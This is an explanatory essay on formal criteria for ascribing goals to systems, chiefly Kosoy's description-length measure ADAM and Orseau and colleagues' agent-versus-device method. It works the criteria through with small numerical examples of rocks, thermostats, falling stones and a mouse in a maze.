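# What simplicity-weighted goal ascription says about rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans

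## Why can any system be said to have a goal, and what does simplicity add?

Goal ascription means explaining what a system does by naming something it aims at, as in "she went out to get milk." People often do this with each other, fairly often with animals, and occasionally with machines. Philosophers have argued for decades about when it is correct, and artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the question because they want to know which systems pursue goals, and which goals. But on the usual mathematical account of a goal, every system has one. One family of proposed repairs, simplicity-plus-performance criteria, ascribes a goal to a system only if the goal is short to state and the system is hard to match at achieving it. An obvious way to check these criteria is to apply them to cases where people think they already know the answer, such as a rock or a human being.

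### Goals as utility functions

Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Her inputs are the look of the sky and, later, whether she gets wet. Her output is to take the umbrella or leave it. The record of last week's inputs and outputs is a trajectory. Her policy is a complete rule for what she would do after every possible history of inputs and outputs, including histories that never occur, such as forty cloudy mornings in a row. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this set-up and lets the policy be probabilistic, so that it gives the chance of each output after each history. Many policies fit last week's trajectory but differ on what she would do tomorrow, so a trajectory can't show which policy she has.

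A utility function gives every possible history a number for how well it meets a goal. Suppose a woman decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. A day counts 1 if she stays dry with her hands free, 0.8 if she carries the umbrella and 0 if she gets soaked, and a history's utility is the sum over its days. Expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. If rain follows a cloudy sky half the time, taking the umbrella is worth 0.8 and leaving it 0.5, so she should take it. Under a clear sky with a 10% chance of rain, leaving it is worth 0.9, so she should leave it. The probabilities come from an environment prior, a set of probabilities over possible worlds, and they matter as much as the goal does. Someone with the same utility function who expected rain after 30% of clear skies would carry an umbrella every day, because under a clear sky taking it would be worth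 0.8 and leaving it 0.7.

### Why every behaviour maximises something

An observer has to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Every policy maximises some utility function, so a definition that gives a goal to any system whose policy does so excludes nothing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine must look like an expected utility maximiser and must therefore pursue goals. His counterexamples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent whose action after each history is chosen at random.

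Suppose a robot has one light sensor, which reads on or off, and can twitch left or right. It runs for ten steps, and at each step it reads the sensor and then twitches. It could face 2 different histories of readings and twitches at the first step, 8 at the second, 32 at the third, and 699,050 over the whole run. Suppose we toss a coin for each history to choose the robot's next twitch, and write the results in a table. That table is the robot's policy, and hardly anyone would say that the robot has a goal.

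We can define a utility function for the robot by setting U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the table's entry for history *h* is the twitch *a*, and 0 otherwise, then adding up the points over the ten steps. The robot scores 10 whatever its sensor does, and a policy that departs from the table after any history that actually comes up scores less. So the robot maximises expected utility. The same construction works equally well for any system, including a person or a dead battery. The utility function it produces is contrived, because it rewards a system for doing exactly what it does.

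Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. As Shah points out, these conditions demand very little when the gambles are over entire histories of the universe, so the theorem does not then prevent us from ascribing a goal to any system. The conditions can demand more when utilities attach to snapshots of the world, because a system then gets no utility for how it reached a given state. But this restriction leaves out things people care about that no snapshot contains.

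A contrived prior can also make arbitrary behaviour optimal, even when the goal is ordinary. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of steps for which its battery holds a charge, and its prior puts nearly all its probability on worlds where any twitch outside the table destroys the battery. Twitching by the table then maximises expected utility. The arbitrary table is now in the robot's beliefs instead of its goal, so a criterion that restricts only the goal will not exclude it.

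An even easier way to ascribe a goal to any system is to assign it a reward of zero everywhere. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classical result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, that this reward is consistent with anything a system does. If all histories are worth the same, every policy is optimal. A goal that looks specific can also amount to a constant utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every walk is then an equally good way of getting cheese, so a random walk counts as optimal cheese-seeking.

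Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that fitting a utility function to a creature does not make it coherent, because coherence also depends on its actual internal preferences. She gives the example of two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and the other with a couple who are deadlocked because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but one would expect them to behave differently later. This is a real limit on judging by trajectories, though it seems less severe for policies, since a policy also covers what each car would do if, say, a storm closed the mountain road. Grace's second point is more relevant here. She notes that a behaviour can be consistent with a hypothesis and still be improbable on it. No observation will ever refute the contrived utility function,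 but an observer can have grounds for ranking it far below other hypotheses.

### Description length

The contrived function is recognizable by its size, measured by description length, which is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) illustrate this with file compression, in which a program shrinks a file by extracting its patterns. A million characters of "01" repeated shrink to a line of code, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly not shrink noticeably. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Anyone can show that K is at most a given length by producing a program of that length that outputs the object. Showing that no shorter program exists is harder, because some candidate programs never halt and no general method can distinguish them from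 those that take a very long time.

K also depends on the programming language, though only up to an additive constant. Suppose that an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes 10,000 bits. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so for every object *x*

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + 10,000,

and the same holds in the other direction with some other constant. Next to a table of 699,050 bits this hardly matters. It matters a great deal for two goals that take 20 and 35 bits to state, since a change of language could reverse their order. Rocks and thermostats are small cases in just this sense.

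The twitching robot's table takes about 699,050 bits, or 87 kilobytes. The contrived utility function contains the whole table plus a short wrapper that awards the points, so ascribing that goal to the robot saves no bits. The umbrella goal is three numbers and a rule for adding them.

A short policy does not prove that a system has a goal, however, because random behaviour can also have a short description. A robot that tosses a fresh coin at every step has a very short policy, "toss a coin". The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of essays by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, makes the general point that an exact record of a random signal is long, but a statistical recipe for producing such signals is short. A table filled in by a pseudo-random number generator would look as patternless as the coin-toss table, but its description need be no longer than the generator's program and settings.

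A goal's simplicity doesn't prove that a system has it either, because the constant utility function is about as short as a utility function can be and fits every system. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats a system with a uniform utility function as having, in effect, no final goals, and as hardly a genuine agent. The criteria therefore also measure performance, meaning how well the system achieves the goal compared with other policies. All policies tie under the constant function, so no system gets credit for performance. The criteria differ in how they combine this credit with the penalty for length into a score.

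### The intentional stance

The idea that ascribing a goal to a system might be justified by making its behaviour easier to predict comes mainly from Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of predicting a chess computer. The physical stance uses the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. The design stance uses the program, assuming that it runs as intended. The intentional stance uses the computer's goals and information to work out the most rational move. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. Someone playing against the best machines of the time could use only the intentional stance, while someone repairing one would want the physical stance.

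In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the procedure as deciding to treat the object as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. Here he put more weight on the claim that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. In one illustration, a human competes at prediction with a Martian who knows only physics. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, learning that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and asking for a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but has to calculate every turn and every touch of the brakes on the way.

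In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) restated the idea in bits. Suppose 900 dots are arranged in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with a few dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the pattern and then the exceptions takes far fewer. If nine dots are wrong and locating each takes about ten bits, the exceptions take about 90 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description. He then applied this to a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A person who knows that the configuration plays chess can predict it by looking for White's best move. Without that knowledge, predicting it requires updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand rounds.

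*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) uses prediction instead of length. On its definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function. Prediction and length are closely related, because an observer who gives probability *p* to what happens next needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record it. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella on half of all days, so that recording her choice without using her goal takes 1 bit a day. An observer who predicts her choice from her goal with 90% confidence, and is right nine days in ten, needs about 0.47 bits a day on average. If the goal takes 30 bits to state, ascribing it saves about 23 bits over a hundred days but adds about 19 over twenty days.

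But "she takes it when it's cloudy" would do about as well, and it mentions no goal. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when it is described directly by its input-output rule, as here. A goal is justified only if it does better than the best device description as well as the bare record, since Newton's laws also do better than a bare record of a planet's positions without giving the planet a goal. Orseau and colleagues' clearest example of a system better described as an agent is the move-choosing network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The device description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description is that it wants to win at Go.

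### Why rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans

A criterion is too broad if it ascribes a goal to a rock, because learning that some new system has a goal would then be uninformative. Dennett raised this worry about a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. A criterion is too narrow if it finds no goal in humans, from whom people got the notion of a goal. It could also ascribe the wrong goal to humans, which may be harder to notice. Idle agents are hard to classify because doing nothing is the best policy for many goals, but a system with no goal might also do nothing. For example, a sentry at a quiet post and a machine with its power off can produce identical trajectories.

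Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues argue that some extra principle has to decide which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Simplicity is one such principle, so their objection applies to it. Dennett would presumably answer that the fit is itself a fact about the system. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether all reasonable choices of language, prior and comparison lead to the same answer about a rock.

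Intuition is divided about the thermostat, so neither verdict on it can count against a criterion for ascribing goals. Dennett accepts it as a limiting case, and Orseau and colleagues treat it as borderline. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter standard that makes the thermostat doubtful. He thinks goal talk should reveal a unity in the behaviour that a mechanical account would miss, as when an animal seeks food in many different ways in response to different sensory cues. Nearly everyone agrees about the rock and the human, so a wrong verdict on either does count against a criterion, and one that gets both right has some claim to settle the thermostat.

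## How do the criteria score a system?

Vanessa Kosoy works on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she combined simplicity and performance in a single formula. She wanted a way to determine, without assuming a goal, whether any given system is an agent and what its goal is. This could be used to infer people's values from their actions, or to study agents that nobody designed, such as those that evolved.

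Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence isn't suited to this purpose. It rates a policy by its expected reward across all computable worlds, with more weight on the simpler ones, and treats the reward as one of the system's inputs. A machine that brilliantly pursued a different goal would get a poor rating. The rating also depends on the choice of programming language, and Kosoy points out that no useful theorem limits how much changing the language can alter it.

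### Kosoy's formula

Kosoy calls her score the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a policy π it is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that have at least as much expected utility as π.

U is a candidate utility function, which can be any function that a program can compute, with values between 0 and 1. M is a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language, and it supplies the environment prior. Every program that M can run counts as a possible world, and a world whose program is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*n*. A ten-bit world therefore gets 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. This is the Solomonoff prior. Machines differ in which programs are short, so choosing M amounts to choosing what the system expects of the world.

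Once we have picked U and M, every policy has an expected utility, and we can look for the shortest program that does at least as well as π, whether or not it behaves like π. The length of this program is the score for performance. If a ten-bit program can match a system at some goal, the system's success at that goal is not very impressive. We then subtract K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that outputs the utility function and the machine together, to account for the complexity of the goal and the beliefs. "Sup" is short for supremum, the highest value that the difference reaches or approaches as U and M vary. The criterion ascribes the goals and beliefs given by the pairs at or near this value.

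The complexity penalty applies to M as well as U because of priors like the one in which any movement not in the robot's table destroys its battery. A machine that favours such worlds has to contain the table, so describing the machine takes about as many bits as describing the table.

Suppose a Go-playing network takes a billion bits to write down, and the shortest program that plays equally well takes 50,000. Suppose also that the rules of Go, the aim of winning and a suitable M take 3,000 bits, and that no other goal gives a better score. Then g is 50,000 − 3,000 = 47,000. Kosoy interprets g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, which here is 47,000 of the network's billion bits. The rest might encode a style of play that wins no extra games.

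### Properties of g

For any computable policy π, g is at most about K(π), because π does as well as itself and so is always a candidate for the shortest rival, and the penalty can only lower the score. Kosoy can therefore read g as a share of the policy's bits. According to Kosoy, there are computable policies with arbitrarily high g for which g is also close to K(π), so nearly all of their description counts toward g.

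AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score if its goal is demanding enough. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, and with such a goal no program can match its results either, so there is no shortest program that does as well and would limit the score. Under a constant utility function, however, a program that does nothing ties with AIXI.

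It may look as if g could never get far above zero. "Do whatever maximises U under M's prior" seems to be a complete description of a best policy, and it is only a constant longer than K(U, M). If it were a program, the credit could never exceed the charge by more than that constant. Kosoy started out with this worry and concluded that a workable measure would have to count computing time as well as length. She later realised that the worry was mistaken, because the sentence in quotation marks is not a program. K counts only programs that actually produce the policy's actions, and no program can work out exact expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior. (She still expects a realistic version of ADAM to count computing time.)

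Changing the language in which K counts bits changes g by at most a constant, a guarantee that Legg and Hutter's measure lacks. Nobody can calculate g exactly, because neither K nor the Solomonoff prior is computable, but one can often find an upper bound. For example, a controller with *n* internal states has a g of at most roughly *n* log *n*, because a table of its transitions takes about that many bits. It is an open problem whether any such controllers come close to this bound.

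A long policy can still have a low score. Kosoy expects most policies to have little agency. She conjectures that policies generated by a recipe that uses coin tosses have an average g no greater than about the length of the recipe. Suppose the recipe "fill in the robot's table by tossing coins" takes 100 bits to write. The resulting table almost certainly takes about 699,050 bits to write, but if the conjecture is right, the average g of such tables is at most about 100.

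### Why contrived goals score about zero

Stating the twitching robot's contrived utility function takes 699,050 bits for the table plus, say, 200 for the wrapper. The table fixes the robot's twitches, so only the sensor readings can vary between runs, and at most 2,046 of the entries can ever be used. A much shorter rival program that lists only those entries earns the maximum utility. The credit is therefore about 2,046 bits, and the score is about −697,000.

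Trimming the utility function so that it also covers only those 2,046 entries raises the score to about −200, all of which is due to the wrapper. A shorter wrapper would bring the score closer to zero, but no wrapper can raise it far above zero. This is because a short program for the trimmed function becomes a short program for the robot if we add an instruction to make whichever twitch earns the point. The shortest rival is therefore never much longer than the goal.

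A commenter on an early version of the proposal thought this distinction was too fine. The wrapper adds very little to the length, so almost no extra length is needed to represent any policy as optimising a contrived reward. The commenter asked whether Kosoy really intended to use that small difference to separate systems with goals from systems without them.

Kosoy replied that she considered the overhead very large, because an acceptable goal has to be much shorter than the policy it explains, which means the overhead has to be well below zero. The commenter then argued that this could never happen, since any trick for compressing the reward function would compress the policy too. Kosoy agreed that this was true of the contrived function but said it was not true of others. Her logic seems right to me, because a goal such as winning at Go doesn't specify which moves to make, so a short statement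 of it doesn't provide a short program for playing well.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had used contrived functions of this kind to argue that it is essentially impossible to ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy uses ADAM to argue the opposite. The formula does at least remove contrived functions as a reason to think that every system has a goal, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring goal is the right one.

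### Counting how many policies do as well

Kosoy also gives a variant that measures performance by how rare it is:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log₂(1/*p*) − K(U, M) ].

Here *p* is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution does at least as well as π. The baseline favours simple policies by giving each program of *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*. If *p* is 1/1,024, the credit is 10 bits.

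If the shortest rival is *k* bits long, it alone contributes 2^−*k* to *p*, so the credit in g′ is at most about *k* bits. It can be less if there are many rivals. Suppose the shortest programs that match π are 16 bits long and there are 64 of them. The credit in g is then 16 bits, but *p* is at least 64/65,536, or 1/1,024, so the credit in g′ is at most 10 bits.

Whether g and g′ always agree up to a constant is an open problem, as is the status of a third version, which averages over utility functions and machines instead of picking the best pair. Kosoy slightly prefers g, mainly because she can show that some policies have a g close to K(π) but doesn't know whether the same holds for the other two versions.

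### A toy room

An example with very small numbers makes the scoring easier to follow. Suppose a controller gets a reading once an hour, cold or hot, and then either turns the heat on or leaves it off. The environment is fixed. Each reading is equally likely to be cold or hot, whatever the heater did before. An hour is comfortable if the controller heats a cold room or leaves a hot one alone. Because the prior is fixed, there is no charge for M, and the charge is just K(U). (Kosoy makes the same simplification when she discusses how to infer a goal from a policy.)

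We can simply stipulate the lengths of four policies, and work out how each one does.

| Policy | Length in bits | Share of hours with heater off | Share of comfortable hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always heat | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heat when cold | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heat when hot | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

There are three ordinary utility functions. The constant function takes 2 bits, "heater off" takes 3 and "comfortable temperature" takes 3.

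All policies tie under the constant function, so the shortest rival to any of them is 2 bits long. Each of the four policies therefore scores 2 − 2 = 0 under that function, and none can have a g below 0. A goal explains a policy better than no goal does only if it scores above 0.

Heat-when-hot looks like a thermostat with its wires crossed. Its contrived utility function gives a point for each hour in which the controller heats a hot room or leaves a cold one alone. Suppose this function takes 4 bits, 3 for the rule and 1 for the wrapper. Only heat-when-hot gets every point, so the shortest policy that does as well is heat-when-hot itself, and the score is 3 − 4 = −1. Every policy is at least as comfortable as heat-when-hot, and always-off keeps the heater off for longer, so "comfortable temperature" and "heater off" both score 2 − 3 = −1. The constant function scores best, so g is 0 and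 the criterion ascribes no goal.

The contrived function here is also the one we would write down for a controller trying to make people uncomfortable. ADAM's only test for whether a goal is contrived is its length, and in this language discomfort takes one bit more to state than comfort.

The variant g′ gives a different ranking. It weights the four policies by 2^−length, scaled to add up to 1, so always-off and always-heat get 1/3 each and the other two get 1/6 each. A policy drawn with these weights has a 1/6 chance of doing as well as heat-when-hot at its contrived goal. That gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and a score of about 2.6 − 4 = −1.4. Every policy does equally well under the constant function, which amounts to having no goal, so its score is 0 − 2 = −2. The contrived goal therefore scores about 0.6 bits higher than having no goal, whereas under g it scores 1 bit lower.

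The reversal happens because even the shortest policy has some length, which g counts as credit and g′ doesn't. I wouldn't give much weight to a difference of a bit or two, since a change of language could easily produce one. Every difference in the toy room is that small, so the results illustrate how the formulas work but can't establish much about real heaters.

### Is it a device or an agent?

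Orseau and colleagues start from a trajectory instead of a policy, and they calculate a probability instead of a score in bits. They begin with even odds that the system is a device or an agent. The device hypothesis is a mixture of input-output rules, and in the most general version of the method a rule that takes ℓ bits to describe has a weight of 2^−ℓ. The agent hypothesis is a mixture of utility functions, which can be weighted by length in the same way. Each rule or utility function assigns a probability to the outputs that the observer saw, given the inputs. Adding these up with their weights gives a likelihood for each hypothesis, M_d for devices and M_g for agents. Since the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule gives

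P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues derive predictions from a utility function by assuming that the agent knows or learns about its environment and usually acts well in it. At each step it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages the probability of the observed behaviour over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If each step offers two actions, only one of which is best, and the system takes the best action in *k* steps out of *T*, this average is 1/[(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)], where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* steps from *T*. For nine good choices out of ten, it is 1/110. A fair coin would produce the same sequence with probability 1/1,024, so the behaviour is about nine times as probable under the goal as under coin tossing.

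If several actions are equally good, the agent chooses among them at random. A constant utility function makes every action equally good, so it predicts the system's behavior no better than random guessing and scores badly here. ADAM also gives such a function little credit, in its case because any policy achieves as much utility as the system does.

Suppose we watch heat-when-hot in the toy room for ten hours, see both readings, and assume for simplicity that neither devices nor agents make mistakes. The 3-bit rule, with a weight of 1/8, and the 4-bit contrived goal, with a weight of 1/16, both predict every action correctly. The constant goal has a weight of 1/4 but gives the ten actions a probability of only 1/1,024, so it hardly affects the result. The trajectory contradicts every other rule and goal. The probability that the controller is an agent is then about (1/16) / (1/8 + 1/16),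 or 1/3.

Watching for another thousand hours would leave the probability of a goal at 1/3, because the rule and the contrived goal make identical predictions. They differ only in the goal's one-bit wrapper, which makes the odds two to one in favour of the device. With a 200-bit wrapper, the odds would be 2^200 to one. So this method also penalises a contrived goal for its wrapper, but if the wrapper is short, the observer remains uncertain, whereas ADAM ascribes no goal.

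The methods also differ in what the competing explanation has to match. In ADAM, a rival policy only has to perform as well as the system, so a Go program with a completely different style qualifies. A device description has to predict the moves the system actually made. The agent description has to predict them too, which is difficult if the goal leaves many moves equally good.

Letting the devices include every computable rule creates a problem, because some of those rules will consist of a general planning program with a goal attached. If the planning program takes 1,000 bits, every agent description has a device description that makes the same predictions and is only 1,000 bits longer, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^1,000 to one. That is hardly a restriction, but in a language where the planning program takes 5 bits, the limit is 32 to one. The limit depends on the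 language because the planning program's length counts towards a device description but not an agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. Since this could make everything look like an agent, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate.

*Agents and Devices* tests simpler versions of its method in a small gridworld, where they class a triangle running in circles as a device and one heading straight for a balloon as an agent. It describes the resulting probability that a system is an agent as subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. ADAM and the device-versus-agent method are both behavioural in Rajcic and Søgaard's sense, since they work from inputs and outputs. A mechanistic method would look for goals in the system's internal states.

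### Measuring intelligence before looking for a goal

In August 2025, Jessica Taylor's *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposed a rule that doesn't penalize a goal for its length. Taylor suggests first measuring a system's intelligence by how far it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as harnessing energy, which help with almost any final goal. A machine that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both harness a lot of energy, so both would count as intelligent even though neither makes the other's product. The rule then compares systems with the same design and intelligence to find important differences in their effects. These two machines differ in what they end up making, which corresponds to what we would ordinarily call their goals.

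This rule excludes arbitrary behaviour without measuring its length. Taylor gives the example of modifying an agent so that it sometimes digs a ditch and fills it in again. This wastes effort and lowers the agent's intelligence, so the modified agent no longer belongs in the comparison. The twitching robot would also do badly, because its table gains it nothing useful for other goals. But agents with some real goals would do badly too. As Taylor acknowledges, an agent that wanted to die as fast as possible would tend not to achieve convergent instrumental goals, so it would count as unintelligent even if it was very good at getting what it wanted. ADAM could give the same agent a high score if its goal was short to state and hard for a simple program to achieve equally well.

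## Does a rock have a goal?

Suppose a rock lies on the floor. Its inputs might be the temperature, or a kick too weak to move it, and its only possible output is to stay where it is. Its only possible policy is therefore to stay after every history. This policy, "always stay", is about as short as a policy can be.

Under any utility function and any prior, the rock's expected utility is both the best and the worst available to it, because its only possible policy is "always stay". ADAM's credit for performance is therefore the length of that policy, whatever goal we try. Suppose that length is 2 bits. If we fix the environment, as in the toy room, and the shortest utility function also takes 2 bits, then g is 2 − 2 = 0. In the variant g′, a randomly drawn policy is certain to do as well as the rock, so the credit is log₂ 1 = 0 and the score is 0 − 2 = −2.

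The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a rock exactly zero, which is also the highest score a rock could get. A system's score can't exceed the sum, over its decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 10 bits, but a rock only ever has one option, and the logarithm of one is zero. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze with cheese in it also scores zero, but it could have scored higher by heading for the cheese.

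Rajcic and Søgaard call this case the Cheese-Craving Stone. They accept that the measure may already handle it, since it gives zero for any goal a system can't affect. But their further point about the mouse in a maze without cheese also applies to the stone. If zero is also the highest value any behaviour could reach, then every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese, and we can't conclude from the zero alone that the goal is absent.

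The method of Orseau and colleagues reaches no verdict on the rock at all. Every device and every goal predicts "stay" with certainty, so the probability that the rock is an agent starts at 1/2 and remains there however long anyone watches. (Taken literally, their formula for mistakes sets aside some probability for a wrong output even when there isn't one, which would lower the figure to 1/12 after ten steps. That is a quirk of the formula and not evidence about rocks.)

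ADAM's score of zero for the rock is also inexact, because it depends on the programming language. In an awkward language, "always stay" might take 10,000 bits and some utility function only 5, and the rock would then score 9,995. Kosoy guarantees only that changing the language shifts the score by at most a constant, which can be large. A rock's score is therefore informative mainly when we compare it with the score of something much more capable in the same language.

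### Which goal fits a rock best?

Even if the rock's score is near zero, some goal must still score highest, and since all goals earn the same credit, it will be the one that is shortest to state. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Suppose that "be low down" takes 3 bits, "convince everyone that this is a rock" takes 40, and the constant function takes 2. The scores are then −1, −38 and 0, so the best description is that the rock has no goal. In a language with a one-bit word for being low down, that goal would win with a score of 1. It would also win for a table, a dead battery or anything else with a single output, so the winning goal depends on the language and not on the rock.

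In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether the goal inferred from a policy stays roughly the same when the language used to count bits changes. She doubts that it does for policies in general, and remarks that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. She expects the goal to be more stable when the score is far above zero.

The two claims have different consequences. Kosoy hopes that ADAM can contribute to an "agent detector", which would take a hypothesis about the universe and pick out the agents in it. A detector that listed each object's best-fitting goal without first checking the score would attribute goals to furniture.

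### Dennett's lectern

In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. He supposes that it is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. On these assumptions, the lectern should stay put, which it does. Dennett says that if such a successful prediction makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is an intentional system.

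Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't predict before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict their behavior.

A penalty for length would not be enough to rule out the lectern's goal. "Stay where you are" is about as short as a goal can be, so it isn't contrived the way the twitching robot's goal was. The lectern fails on performance, because nothing else it could have done would have served the goal less well.

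Lifelessness isn't what disqualifies a rock either. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path. From this the electrician drew practical advice, which was to protect an underground pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett suspects that such talk works for the wrong reasons, but he grants that it works at least a little.

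Dennett argues that the difference between lecterns and people would remain even if our science were perfect. A physicist who could predict both without mentioning goals would still miss a pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations, all with nearly the same effect on the market. Saying that the broker wants to buy the shares groups all of these together. The lectern only ever does one thing, so there is nothing to group.

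### A stone that falls

A falling stone at least does something that needs explaining. Suppose someone throws a stone horizontally at 10 metres a second from a 20-metre cliff, taking gravity to be 10 metres per second squared. After one second the stone is 15 metres above the ground and 10 metres out from the cliff. After two seconds it lands, 20 metres from the foot of the cliff.

Orseau and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but object that this doesn't explain the parabola. If our stone wanted to land as soon as possible and could move freely, it would go straight down instead of travelling those 20 metres. If it only wanted to land eventually, almost any path would do. Newtonian physics predicts the path directly.

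Some invented numbers show how this counts against the goal. Suppose an observer records the stone's position every tenth of a second, and each time thinks that it could go to any of eight places next. Four of the eight are equally good ways of getting to the ground, so the goal gives the stone's actual move a probability of 1/4. Newton's laws pick out the right place every time. If the goal takes 10 bits to state and the laws and launch speed take 30, then the two hypotheses are level after one second:

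- agent: 2^−10 × (1/4)^10 = 2^−30
- device: 2^−30

By the time the stone lands, ten steps later, the agent's figure has dropped to 2^−50 while the device's hasn't changed. The odds are now about a million to one that the stone is a device, and a longer fall would raise them further. Adding "along a parabola" to the goal would require the goal to contain the physics as well.

ADAM also gives the stone a low score, but that score doesn't depend on the parabola. A rival only has to be as good at reaching the ground, and "always go down" is as good and takes only a few bits to describe. Whatever goal we try, g can't be much more than the 30 bits needed to describe the stone's own motion.

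The million-to-one odds depend on the eight places, which the observer supplied. A real stone could only have gone to one of them. If the observer lists only what the stone could physically have done, it has one possible output at each step, like the rock on the floor. The probability that it is an agent then goes back to 1/2, because the method can't distinguish agents from non-agents without a set of alternatives.

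### A rock that blocks a pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a harder case in *Discovering Agents*. A rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow of water as well as anything could. They argue that a compression-based criterion, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, may wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because such a criterion depends only on what a system actually does.

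The charge holds up if we treat the rock's size as its output. Suppose there are 1,024 possible sizes, only one of them blocks the pipe, and the observer knows the pipe's width. Naming the right size takes 10 bits. If "reduce the flow" takes only 6 bits, the odds are 16 to 1 that the rock is an agent. If the goal takes 15 bits, the odds are 32 to 1 that it isn't.

The full version of ADAM is less likely to ascribe a goal to the rock, because it also subtracts the bits needed to specify the prior. The rock has no input about the pipe's width, so the width has to be in its prior. If that takes another 10 bits, the score is 10 − 16 = −6, which is worse than having no goal. The simplified version, which fixes the environment, does not subtract these bits, so the rock scores 10 − 6 = 4 bits.

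Kenton and colleagues prefer a causal test. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm, for example, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

A mouse in the middle of a row of three squares illustrates the test. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter next checks whether the mouse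 still responds to the cheese's likely location when its choice no longer affects anything. If it stops responding, it was adapting for the sake of the consequences. A similar check separates what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse values reaching a square only as a means to the cheese, it should stop responding to how slippery the ice is once reaching that square no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

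ADAM and the causal test give the same result for the rock but different results for this mouse. A single choice between left and right takes only about one bit to describe, so the mouse's g can't be much higher than a rock's. Kenton and colleagues raise this as a general problem for compression, because a policy that is already very short can't be compressed much. Their own test avoids the problem, since even a very simple policy may adapt.

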